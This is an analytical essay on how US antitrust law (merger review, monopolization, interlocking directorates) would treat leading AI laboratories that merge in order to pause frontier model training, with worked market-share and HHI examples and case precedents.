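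Chinese law requires notification when the parties' sales exceed set thresholds, and has no full-function test. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a pool of those two might fall below the thresholds. Google and Meta earn money from Chinese advertisers, so their participation would make a filing more likely. The Chinese authority can also require notification of deals below the thresholds. Delay alone can end a deal, as in 2023, when Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower after Chinese approval did not arrive in time.

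The European Commission is the foreign authority best placed to stop a worldwide pool, because every leading American developer has customers in the EU and would find it very expensive to leave. The CMA would have comparable power over a pool that included Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. In 2023 the CMA forced Microsoft to restructure its worldwide purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. China's influence would depend on how much the members relied on Chinese sales or suppliers. If they relied little on both, the pool could close without China's approval more easily than without the Commission's.

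## Would the merger be allowed?

A court hearing a Section 7 case first decides which market the merger affects. The plaintiff must then show that the merger is likely to reduce competition in that market. According to the course notes of Applied Antitrust (2026), plaintiffs usually rely on market shares, an explanation of how the merger would do harm, or both. The companies can reply that the shares are misleading or that the merger has benefits, but they need more evidence if the plaintiff's case is strong. A merger of the leading AI developers would probably fail this test, especially if its stated purpose was to slow development.

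Section 7 would apply to every design except, normally, the contract pool, whose members acquire nothing from one another.

### Five possible markets

A market in antitrust law is a group of products for which buyers have no good substitute. The usual test is whether a single company that owned the whole group could profitably raise prices slightly, often by 5%. Suppose 1,000 subscribers pay $20 a month for AI assistants and each costs $8 to serve, for a total profit of $12,000. At $21, a sole owner would make $13 per subscriber, so its profit would still rise if up to 76 of them cancelled. If more than that would switch to free models, paid assistants are too narrow a market, and the court must include the free models.

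The test can use a drop in quality instead of a price increase. For a pause, a court could ask whether a sole owner could improve its models more slowly without losing too many customers.

At least five markets are plausible:

- frontier models, meaning the development of the most capable general-purpose models, which a pause would restrict directly;
- paid assistants for consumers;
- coding tools for programmers;
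- access to models for developers who build their own products on them;
- research talent, where the laboratories compete as employers and a merger could lower pay.

Likely harm in any one of these markets is enough for a violation, so the companies would have to defend all five.

The market for frontier models is the least conventional because it consists largely of research. The law firm Freshfields describes a recent precedent that would help the government. The heart valve maker Edwards wanted to buy JenaValve, which was developing a device to treat leaking aortic valves. Edwards already owned the only other company running American clinical trials of such a device. In January 2026 a federal court blocked the purchase. The court relied on internal company documents and witness testimony in accepting the FTC's proposed market, which covered research and development as well as sales.

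Market definition in AI is otherwise unsettled. Keyte, Song and Li (2024), in *Generative AI*, divide the industry into four levels: inputs such as chips and data, the development of models, their release, and the products built on them. It is unclear whether courts will treat models, chips and cloud services as separate markets or as one. The distinction matters most when a chip maker buys a developer, and less when two laboratories merge, because they compete at the same level.

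In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In coding, it put Anthropic at 54% and OpenAI at 21%. These estimates are a year old and come from an interested party, so a court would want the companies' own sales records.

Rapid change in the AI market could help the companies defend a merger. In November 2025 the FTC lost its monopolization case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out of its market definition. A merged AI developer could similarly argue that an earlier market definition no longer applies. But Meta's market changed during years of litigation, whereas a court reviewing a proposed merger would look at laboratories that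 are competing now.

Google's participation would raise a further problem. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, quote a 2025 ruling on Google's illegal monopoly in internet search. The judge found that generative AI companies were better able to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, and he spared Google the harshest penalties. If Google merged with OpenAI, it would absorb one of the competitors that had justified that leniency.

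### The concentration index

Once a court has defined the market, it can measure how concentrated that market is, usually with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. It is close to zero when there are many small companies and 10,000 when there is only one.

*Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice and the FTC's 2023 Merger Guidelines classes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market.

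If five developers have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. A merger between two companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

| Which developers merge | Combined share | Increase in index | Index after merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two smallest | 25% | 300 | 2,550 |
| The two largest | 55% | 1,500 | 3,750 |
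| The three largest | 75% | 3,700 | 5,950 |
| All five | 100% | 7,750 | 10,000 |

All four mergers would trigger the agencies' presumption, even the one between the two smallest developers. By Menlo's estimates of business spending, a merger of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would raise the index by nearly 5,000 points.

### Whether the presumption still stands

The presumption comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The second and third largest of the Philadelphia area's 42 commercial banks had agreed to merge, which would have given them at least 30% of the area's business. The Court held that a court must block a merger that creates a company with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration, unless the companies produce evidence that competition will not suffer.

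The agencies' thresholds are stricter than this precedent. Competition on the Merits' *Antitrust Academy* warns against confusing the two, because only the Court's presumption is law. A merger of the two smallest developers in the example would produce a share of 25%, below the Court's 30%, and would raise the index only about half as much as the Philadelphia merger would have. A judge could therefore decline to presume it illegal. A merger of the two or three largest would clearly fall under the Court's presumption as well as the agencies'.

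Under the 2010 guidelines, the presumption applied only if the index was above 2,500 and the increase was more than 200. The agencies returned to their 1982 thresholds in 2023, as part of what the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes as a more aggressive approach to mergers. The change makes no difference in this example, because even a merger of the two smallest developers would narrowly exceed the 2010 thresholds.

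After the change of administration, Ferguson announced that the 2023 Guidelines would remain the FTC's framework for merger review, partly because constant revision undermines the agencies' credibility. In October 2025, Covington still considered it unclear whether the new leadership would use the Guidelines' more novel theories (*Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, 2025). In January 2026, according to Freshfields, the court in the Edwards case endorsed the Guidelines. That same month, an FTC lawyer said that they help the agency assess AI mergers in a volatile industry (Brown, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, 2026).

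Many critics say the presumption relies on outdated economics and puts a heavy burden on companies on thin evidence. One critique, Truth on the Market's *How a Bad Presumption Became Too Useful to Kill*, concedes that the current enforcers show no sign of abandoning it and that the Supreme Court is unlikely to intervene soon. The announcement of the Federalist Society's September panel, *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), notes that states had recently invoked the presumption against Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, although they put the combined share in some markets at only about 27%. Even if the Supreme Court weakened the presumption, a merger of the leading AI developers would remain vulnerable, because the plaintiff would also have direct evidence of harm.

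### Harm to innovation

That evidence would mostly concern innovation. Sayyed (2024), in *Non-Price Effects in Mergers*, quotes the 2010 guidelines, under which the agencies asked whether a merged company would innovate less than its parts would have separately. The merged company might put less effort into an existing project or have less reason to start a new one.

A merger could slow AI development even if nobody involved cared about safety, because a new product often takes customers from a competitor. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to train and would earn its developer $14 billion before that cost, including $6 billion from customers who leave one particular competitor. The developer gains $4 billion, so it trains the model. If it merges with that competitor, the $6 billion only moves from one part of the company to another. The model then adds $8 billion in earnings, which is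 less than it costs, so the merged company does not train it.

A merger does not always have this effect. The 2010 guidelines acknowledged that remaining rivals might supply enough innovation, or that the merged company might do research more efficiently. In 2004 a divided FTC closed its investigation of Genzyme's purchase of Novazyme, although the two had been the only companies developing a treatment for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, argued that combining their knowledge could bring a treatment to patients sooner. The decision would be a useful precedent for laboratories that merged to make faster progress, but not for those that merged to slow down.

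In an ordinary innovation case, the plaintiff has to predict from economic incentives that the merged company will do less research, and the companies' executives testify that they plan to do more. If AI companies merged in order to pause, their executives could not give that testimony. The plaintiff could cite Amodei's essays, Altman's remarks about a merger, and the board papers the companies had filed with the agencies.

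A judge in San Francisco relied on such evidence in *United States v. Bazaarvoice* (2014). Bazaarvoice, which sold software that displays customer reviews on shopping websites, had bought its closest competitor. Its executives had written beforehand that the purchase would remove that competitor and relieve pressure on prices. The judge ruled the merger illegal and was not persuaded that rapid change in the industry should protect it.

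Customers would lose the use of a better model during a pause, even if the model were released later. The companies could answer that a pause only postpones innovation, and that answer would be more persuasive if the merged company had planned a brief delay for specified tests and had funded the next training run.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

The companies would then try to show that other competitors could replace the competition lost in the merger. They could point to developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Keyte and colleagues cite a British count of more than 300 publicly available foundation models by April 2024.

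The number of rival models matters less than their quality. The Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened* requires entry to be timely, likely and sufficient. New competitors must enter the market before the merger harms customers, and at least one must match the scale and strength of one of the merging companies. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model for law firms would not replace OpenAI. A Chinese developer might come closer, but for security reasons some American businesses and government bodies will not use its models.

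A court would count developers that already sell competing models when it calculates market shares. Suppose that Chinese and open-weight developers, all of them small, held half of a wider market. The five shares in the example would fall to 15, 12.5, 10, 7.5 and 5%. A merger of the three largest would still produce a company with 37.5% of the market and add 925 points, so the presumption would apply. A merger of the two smallest would add only 75 points, too few to trigger it.

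This defence is also in tension with the purpose of the merger. The agencies check whether the companies' claims about entry are consistent with their reasons for merging. If outsiders could quickly replace the merged laboratories, the frontier would keep advancing and the pause would achieve little. If they could not, the pause might work, but the merger would have removed competition that nobody could replace. The companies could argue in court that outsiders are strong enough to keep prices down but too weak to advance the frontier. That might answer a claim about the price of assistants, but it would concede the harm to innovation.

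### Shared chips and a struggling laboratory

If three laboratories each planned to spend $10 billion on similar training runs, a merged company could do one run and save $20 billion. Courts will consider such savings as evidence that a merger would not actually reduce competition, but the Supreme Court has said that they are no defence to a merger that is otherwise illegal. Lande and Bush, in *The Efficiency Rebuttal in the New Merger Guidelines*, would exclude savings from the analysis of any merger of competitors, because they find no basis for considering them in the text of the Clayton Act.

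The companies would have to show that the savings required a merger. Laboratories can rent computing power from each other or build a data centre together without merging, and the Department of Justice gives credit for savings only where a contract would be impractical. The companies would also need to prove reliably how much they would save, and show that the savings would soon protect competition instead of only raising their profits.

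More basically, the $20 billion would be hard to count in the merger's favor because the merged company would save it by cancelling two of three competing models. Section 7 is meant to prevent that loss of competition. Savings from running the remaining chips more efficiently would be easier to count, but a pause would leave many of those chips without training work.

A failing laboratory could merge with a competitor if it met the conditions the Supreme Court set in *Citizen Publishing*. It must face a grave probability of business failure, have little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and have no other available purchaser. The agencies apply these conditions strictly. A laboratory that spends more than it earns does not qualify while investors are willing to fund it. An offer from any other buyer counts as a reasonable alternative if it exceeds the laboratory's liquidation value,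 which is the most its assets could fetch for use outside the market. Cloud and chip companies would probably pay more than that for a frontier laboratory's researchers and models.

Google or Meta could not easily claim that its AI division was failing, because the agencies ask whether the division's losses bring benefits elsewhere in the company, such as more sales of other products. A better model may attract users to a search engine or social network.

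A weaker version of this defence comes from *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974). The Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because the acquired company had committed nearly all its usable reserves to existing customers, so its past sales overstated its ability to compete for new ones. A laboratory with many subscribers but no chips for its next model would be similar. This defence could help a struggling developer merge with a healthy one, but not a group of leaders that had all secured the computing power to continue. The court in the Edwards case rejected a similar argument about a weakened competitor.

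### Safety as a benefit of the merger

The companies' real reason for merging would be safety, which a court could most easily consider as a form of product quality. Businesses that let AI agents handle their files want to know that the agents will not delete or leak them. If the merged laboratories tested their models more thoroughly, and their agents became more reliable as a result, customers would get a better product. This benefit falls within the market, so the Guidelines do not rule it out.

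The nearest precedent is discouraging for such a merger. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order to undo a hospital group's purchase of a physicians' practice in Nampa, Idaho, which had given the group nearly 80% of the town's primary care. The trial judge believed the group had bought the practice mainly to improve patient care and might succeed. The appeals court held that better care was not enough unless the group showed that it would prevent the harm to competition and could not be achieved without the merger.

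AI companies would have trouble with both requirements. Each can already test its own models for longer, as Anthropic does with its 14-day wait. They would answer that a developer that waits too long alone loses out to competitors, but that amounts to arguing that competition is harmful, which the Supreme Court refused to consider in *Professional Engineers*. They might add that they needed to merge because Section 1 forbids them to agree on a pause by contract. A judge is unlikely to count a restraint as a benefit of the merger just because it would be illegal without the merger.

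A merger could also reduce safety for customers. A business that distrusts one developer's precautions can now switch to another that takes more care. If all the leading developers merged, that business would have to accept whatever precautions the merged company chose.

Most of the benefit that advocates expect from a pause would go to people who are not customers. The Department of Justice does not credit benefits outside the relevant market if they would not prevent the harm within it. *Philadelphia National Bank* is stricter, since the Court refused to save an anticompetitive merger on "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The banks had argued that a larger bank would bring business to Philadelphia and could compete with New York's banks for large loans. The Court replied that gains in one market could not justify harm in another. AI companies that wanted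 to merge to keep up with China would probably get the same answer.

This rule could perversely lead a court to credit a small improvement for subscribers while ignoring a large reduction in danger to everyone else. But judges in a merger case have no obvious way to compare slower progress in software with a disputed probability of catastrophe. Congress set a standard for banks in the Bank Merger Act of 1966, three years after the Philadelphia decision. The Act allows an anticompetitive merger if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm to competition. Congress could write a similar test for AI mergers and name an agency to apply it.

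Even without a statute, the federal agencies may decline to sue, for reasons a court could not consider. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin wanted to combine their rocket businesses in a joint venture, the United Launch Alliance. The FTC believed this would end competition for many government launches, but the Defense Department concluded that the national security benefits outweighed the harm, and the FTC allowed the venture with conditions on how it treated other companies. This is the best precedent for a pooled AI developer, but the Defense Department was both the main customer for the rockets and the judge of the benefits. A pooled developer would have millions of private customers, who could sue even if the agencies did not.

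### Selling a laboratory or licensing its models

The agencies often allow a merger once the companies have agreed to remedy its harm. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes a Justice Department official who calls structural remedies, such as selling a business, an "efficient default" because they have worked better than promises about future conduct. But the FTC accepted some promises about conduct in May 2026, when it settled its investigation of 365 Retail Markets' purchase of Cantaloupe, which provides payment technology for vending machines and unattended shops.

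Selling a business would work poorly for a pause. To replace a lost frontier developer, the buyer would need researchers, chips, model weights and a plan to train new models. That would make it a strong competitor, and the merged company would again fall behind if it stopped training. A buyer that promised not to train would not restore the lost competition, and its promise could itself violate Section 1.

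The sale might not satisfy the agencies either. If the three largest developers in the example merged and sold the one with 20% to an outsider, the remaining two would still have 55% of the market, and the index would have risen by 1,500.

HPE's purchase of Juniper, another maker of networking equipment, is a recent precedent for licensing. In a 2025 settlement, HPE agreed to sell one of its wireless networking businesses and to offer competitors a licence to the source code of Juniper's AI software for managing networks. A merged AI developer could similarly license its model weights. But if the licence allowed further training, competitors could start from the world's most advanced models while the merged company paused development. That would defeat the purpose of the pause by helping them take the lead and spread the technology more widely.

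A licence could allow competitors to use and sell the existing models but not to build better ones. The merged company could also promise to keep its prices down and serve all customers on equal terms. The company could still pause under these remedies, but they would protect customers only from higher prices and worse access, not from the loss of innovation. A court that thought lost innovation was the main problem would probably reject them.

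Merging companies can propose their own remedy to the court. The private equity firm GTCR owned one maker of coatings for medical devices and wanted to buy another, Surmodics. The FTC sued, and GTCR offered to sell part of its existing business. In November 2025 a federal judge found that selling that part would preserve enough competition and refused to block the purchase. Two AI developers whose products overlapped only in coding tools might succeed with a similar offer. Developers that compete in every important product would have to sell most of what they planned to merge.

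### AI deals and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

No recent AI deal is a close precedent for such a merger. When SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk already controlled both companies. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepared training data for laboratories but was not a frontier developer. Nvidia and Groq both designed chips, but theirs was a licensing and hiring deal, not an outright merger. Keyte and colleagues observed in 2024 that nearly all the mergers the agencies had challenged in court under the 2023 Guidelines were between direct competitors, and that few AI deals were. The lack of court challenges to AI deals is therefore weak evidence of how the agencies would treat a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic.

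Federal merger enforcement was fairly light between the start of 2025 and March 2026. White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) counts three new court challenges in that period. The agencies won the Edwards case and lost the GTCR case, and the third was still pending. It also counts 11 structural remedies, one conduct remedy and one that mixed the two. Companies proposing an ordinary merger can therefore often reach a settlement, but companies merging to pause AI development would have few acceptable terms to offer.

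The states have been less accommodating. Besides the Paramount case, they challenged the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of its competitor Tegna in the first half of 2026, while the federal agencies were settling a number of cases, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*.

If the federal government or a large state sued, a court would almost certainly block a merger of the three leading developers and would probably block a merger of two of them. A merger of two minor developers would have a reasonable chance of being allowed, particularly if one was running out of money or computing power, but a pause by those two alone would barely slow frontier development.

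## After closing: a pause by one firm

After the merger closes, the laboratories are one firm. If its board votes to stop training larger models for a year, Section 1 does not apply to that vote, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Copperweld*. A plaintiff would therefore have to rely mainly on Section 2, which concerns how a firm gains or keeps a monopoly. A monopolist does not violate Section 2 merely by producing less.

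### Why a monopolist may make less

The standard definition of monopolization comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Grinnell Corporation* (1966). A firm must have monopoly power, which is "the power to control prices or exclude competition", and must have acquired or kept it deliberately rather than through a better product, business skill or luck.

Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large market share. Grinnell's 87% share left no doubt, and the opinion cites earlier cases in which shares of 90% and of more than two thirds had been enough. The Ninth Circuit generally looks for about 65%. In the earlier example of five developers, the two largest would have a combined share of 55%, which is probably too low, but the three largest would have 75%.

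Even a firm with a 75% market share could normally pause lawfully. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a complaint that Verizon had neglected competitors' orders for access to its New York telephone network. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that neither having a monopoly nor charging monopoly prices is unlawful without "an element of anticompetitive conduct".

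Monopoly pricing usually reduces output. Suppose a firm has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve, so it earns $120 million a month. If it raised the price to $30 and kept only 7 million subscribers, it would earn $154 million. Customers would be worse off, but any competitor could still serve the 3 million who left. A pause restricts quality instead of quantity. It also gives competitors time to catch up, whereas exclusionary conduct makes it harder for them to compete.

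Scalia defended the rule by arguing that the prospect of monopoly profits encourages firms to take risks and innovate. This argument fits a pause badly, because the firm would collect those profits while it suspended innovation. But his other reasons still apply. He denied that judges may "insist that a monopolist alter its way of doing business" whenever a different approach might increase competition, and he doubted that courts could supervise a firm's daily operations. A judge who ordered an AI developer to resume training would have to decide how large the next model should be and how much testing it needed.

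### When growth is the offence

A merged developer grew partly by combining with rivals, so a plaintiff could argue that the merger itself was monopolization. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* in *Trinko* cites *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911) for the principle that a monopoly is not illegal in itself, but Standard Oil lost that case. It had put the shares of many oil companies into one New Jersey corporation, and the Supreme Court held that a combination on this scale raised a presumption of intent to dominate the industry by abnormal means. The Court found that Standard's later conduct confirmed the presumption, and it upheld the order to break up the company.

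Grinnell also gained a monopoly by buying competitors. It made sprinklers and controlled three companies that monitored burglar and fire alarms from central stations. Those companies had bought 30 competitors, and officials of seven of the acquired firms had promised to stay out of the business for at least five years. Between 1955 and 1961, Grinnell's companies offered to buy at least eight more, including four of the five largest that remained. They had also divided territories and services, and one of them threatened retaliation against firms that planned to open alarm stations.

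If the merged firm paused, it would have a reason to buy any outside developer that came close to overtaking it. Each purchase might look minor in merger review, but a series of them could be strong evidence that the firm was deliberately maintaining its monopoly. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the firm had monopoly power at the time of the lawsuit, which the FTC failed to do in its case over Meta's purchases.

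A remedy like the one in *Grinnell* would also end a pause. The U.S. Supreme Court approved orders that Grinnell sell its three alarm companies and buy no others in the market. It added that the largest, which had 73% of the market, must give up part of its own business. If a court split a merged AI developer in this way, it would recreate the separate laboratories whose race the merger had ended.

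### Chips, researchers and data

The firm could instead try to stop outsiders by buying up what they need to train models. In *American Tobacco Co. v. United States* (1946), the three largest cigarette makers had begun buying large amounts of cheap tobacco just as makers of cheaper cigarettes were becoming serious competitors. The three companies could not explain what they did with this tobacco, which was worse than the tobacco in their own brands. The government argued that they bought it to deprive the cheaper brands of supplies. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions, which also rested on much other evidence.

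A paused developer that kept ordering chips would raise the same suspicion. Suppose manufacturers can supply 10 million suitable chips next year, and the firm needs 4 million to run its existing models. If it orders 8 million, outsiders can buy only 2 million. Chips it owned before the pause are less of a problem, because leaving them idle doesn't reduce next year's supply.

*Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007) could help the firm. A sawmill accused a larger one of paying too much for logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the high bids had caused the larger mill to sell its timber at a loss, and that it would probably recover the loss later. Idle chips earn nothing, so the loss would be easy to prove. Recovery would be harder to prove if the firm had acted out of fear of AI and did not expect larger profits afterwards. But the test assumes that the buyer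 uses what it buys, and a court might not apply it to chips the firm bought only to keep from others.

The Ninth Circuit distinguishes hiring people to use their talent from hiring them to deny it to a competitor (*Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler*, 1990). A paused laboratory that moved its researchers to safety work would be using their talent, but one that paid them to do nothing might not be. Either laboratory would have to rely on generous pay to keep them, since California law voids most promises by employees not to join a competitor.

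Data can be copied, so buying a licence leaves others free to buy one too, unless the licence is exclusive. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly partly through exclusive contracts with phone and browser makers. A developer that was not training anything would struggle to explain why it needed exclusive rights to training data.

### Contracts with suppliers

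The merged firm is a single actor only for its own decisions. A contract with a chip maker or cloud provider is concerted action because it involves two separate companies. Most such contracts are harmless. If the firm cancels an order because it has stopped training, the supplier's consent to the cancellation doesn't restrain any other company. A promise by the supplier not to serve other developers is much riskier.

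Courts would judge one such promise under the rule of reason. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to a single buyer's agreement with one supplier to drop another. The analysis changes when a group of suppliers is involved. Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, and each agreed on condition that its competitors did the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had conspired with one another through the retailer. An AI developer that persuaded chip makers, one after another, to cut off laboratories that would not pause could create the same kind of conspiracy.

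A supplier can still generally decide for itself whom to sell to, a freedom that Scalia reaffirmed in *Trinko*, so a chip maker could refuse to supply a laboratory it thought was reckless. The merged firm could also publish its reasons for pausing and hope that suppliers found them convincing, but it should not ask them for assurances in return.

Shared safety rules could also bring the firm back under Section 1. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are promoting a standards body for frontier AI that they expect to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. They disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. If the three merged, their discussions would become internal, but a standards body that also included Meta or SpaceXAI would still bring competitors together. A shared test would carry little antitrust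 risk, but a rule that every member must stop training when one model failed the test would be an agreement to pause.

### Directors with another business

A company normally cannot conspire with its own officers, but it may be able to if an officer has a separate interest in achieving the illegal objective. Lower courts call this the independent personal stake exception, and they recognised it long before Stevens allowed it in *American Needle*. The Fourth Circuit, for example, accepted it in *Greenville Publishing v. Daily Reflector* (1974).

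Suppose a director owns $5 million of shares in the merged firm and $50 million in an outside developer. If the pause lowers the value of the first holding by a tenth and raises the second by a tenth, the director gains a net $4.5 million, which counts as a separate stake. A salary or bonus from the merged firm normally does not count, because almost every officer has one and the exception would then apply in almost every case.

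The exception is narrow in practice. In *Oksanen v. Page Memorial Hospital* (1991), a doctor claimed that competing doctors had conspired with a hospital to exclude him. The Fourth Circuit gave little weight to the competing doctors' private interests, since they only made recommendations and the hospital's board decided. One conflicted director on a board of twelve would therefore be unlikely to turn a pause into a conspiracy, particularly if the others would have voted for it anyway. The risk would be serious if that director controlled the vote.

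Section 8 of the Clayton Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations if each exceeds a size threshold. It doesn't require proof of harm. The FTC set the 2026 threshold at $54,402,000 of capital, surplus and undivided profits, which any leading AI developer would exceed.

The statute allows shared directors where the companies compete only slightly. The exceptions depend on "competitive sales", meaning a company's revenue from products that compete with the other company's. A shared director may stay if any of these conditions holds:

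- either company has competitive sales below $5,440,200;
- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its total sales;
- both companies' competitive sales are below 4% of their total sales.

These exceptions suit AI badly. A diversified technology company with total sales of $400 billion could share a director with the merged firm even if it earned $6 billion from competing models, because that is only 1.5% of its sales. A start-up with excellent researchers but no product could also share a director with the merged firm, even if it were the firm's most dangerous competitor.

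A director who becomes ineligible because one of the companies changes may also stay for up to a year, long enough to serve through an entire pause. The usual remedy for a breach of Section 8 is to remove the director. A breach would not by itself make the pause illegal, but it would give a plaintiff good evidence of a separate interest.

### Three pauses compared

Small changes in how the firm pauses would expose it to different claims.

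| What the merged firm does | Main legal question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses alone | Has it excluded anyone? | Lawful |
| Pauses after an outside developer promises to do the same | Have they made an agreement? | Probably illegal if the promises depend on each other |
| Pauses and refuses to supply a dependent competitor | Must it keep supplying? | Usually lawful, with a narrow exception |

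A firm that pauses alone has the simplest defence and does not need the antitrust exemption that AI companies have requested. It may set in advance the conditions for resuming and watch what its competitors do. The main remaining danger is that a plaintiff cites the pause in a late challenge to the merger.

An outside developer's promise changes this even if the merged firm would have paused anyway. If the two exchange promises, they are in the same position as the contract pool, except that one of them now has the market power of several former competitors. An agreement doesn't require a formal contract. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and proposed restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors followed the plan, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to prove a conspiracy.

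The promises might also be public. Suppose Meta announced that it would stop training if the merged firm did, and the merged firm stopped a week later. A plaintiff would say that the merged firm had accepted Meta's offer. The firm could defend itself with board minutes showing that it had set the date for stopping before Meta spoke. *Buist* may clarify how far firms can go in public statements. Huamani reports that Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in that case, argues that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among profit-seeking companies is itself dangerous.

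Asking another developer to promise a pause can be illegal even if it refuses. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20%. Braniff's head refused and gave the government a recording of the call. Together the two airlines had about 76% of the passengers at their shared hub in Dallas, and an appeals court held in 1984 that the proposal could be attempted monopolization under Section 2. A merged AI developer with 55% of the market would face much the same legal risk if it asked a competitor with 20% to stop training.

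In the third case, the competitor depends on the merged firm's models. Suppose an independent company sells a coding tool that runs on them, and the merged firm has its own coding tool. If the merged firm trains no new model, it has none to supply, so the competitor has no claim over new models and any dispute would be about the existing ones.

Firms may generally choose their customers. In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them too much for access to its lines and its own retail customers too little. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim because antitrust law did not require AT&T to sell them access. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Holds Price Squeezes Generally Cannot Be Challenged* explains that AT&T's duty to sell came from telecommunications regulation. An AI developer could therefore charge the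 coding company $15 per user for access while selling its own finished tool for $14, as long as it had no antitrust duty to supply and its retail price was not predatory.

The exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski areas at Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It cancelled the ticket, then refused to sell its smaller competitor lift tickets even at the full retail price. The jury could conclude that the larger owner was giving up immediate income to weaken its competitor. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court placed this case "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. Verizon had never dealt with its competitors voluntarily, and it did not sell anyone else the services they wanted.

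The coding company would be closer to the exception than Verizon's competitors were, because the AI developer had chosen to sell it access and still sold the same access to others. But in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit read the exception to apply only when the sole conceivable reason for ending a profitable relationship is to exclude competition. Safety could be another reason. If the coding company had been using the developer's models to train its own, the developer could plausibly say it cut off access to protect the pause. That defence would be weak if the developer cut off only companies that competed with its products.

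Some lower courts have also required a monopolist to share an "essential facility". The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* describes such a facility as something a competitor needs, cannot reasonably duplicate and cannot obtain elsewhere. It adds that *Trinko* put the doctrine's survival in doubt. Even if the doctrine survives, a company that could switch to an open-weight model would have trouble invoking it.

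Regulation might weaken these claims further, because Scalia saw less need for antitrust law where regulators already protect competition. Verizon had already paid the Treasury $3 million and owed its competitors $10 million over the same failures. The Information reports that the Trump administration is setting up a first system for policing developers of superintelligence. A system that dealt only with safety would not reduce the need for antitrust law.

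This assumes that the developer counts as one firm. If a court regarded it as a club of competitors, an excluded company would have a stronger claim. Scalia noted that concerted refusals raise greater concerns and are simpler to remedy, by admitting the outsider on the same terms as everyone else.

### Coverage and concentration

A lawful pause by one firm slows the frontier only until an outsider overtakes that firm. Suppose the second-largest of the five developers is one month behind the largest, the third three months, the fourth six and the fifth nine, while the best foreign developer is twelve months behind. These lags are invented, and the shares come from the earlier example. If everyone outside the merger keeps training at the same speed, how long the pause remains effective depends on which developers have merged.

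| Which developers merge | Share | Months until an outsider draws level | Merger, if challenged | Monopoly power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two smallest | 25% | 0 | Reasonable chance | No |
| The two largest | 55% | 3 | Probably blocked | Probably not |
| The three largest | 75% | 6 | Almost certainly blocked | Probably |
| All five | 100% | 12 | Almost certainly blocked | Yes |

The merger with the best chance of clearance would achieve nothing here, because three developers are already ahead of the merged firm. Merging all five would gain a year but end competition among American frontier developers, which Section 7 exists to prevent. Merging the two largest would gain only three months and would be hard to get through review.

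The real delays could be shorter, because customers who wanted better models would move to the outsiders, who could spend the extra revenue on training. The delays could also be longer if outsiders had relied on the leaders' research or trained on their models' output. Either way, the merged firm would lose market share as the pause went on, so it might no longer have monopoly power by the time a Section 2 case came to trial.

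A narrower merger could be enough if the remaining developers slowed down for their own reasons, or if a statute required them to. Otherwise, the merged firm's managers would see outsiders catching up and have to resume training, let them pass or try to stop them. The managers could resume training or let the outsiders pass without breaking antitrust law. If they tried to stop the outsiders by buying them, taking their chips or asking them to pause too, they would risk liability under Section 1 or Section 2.
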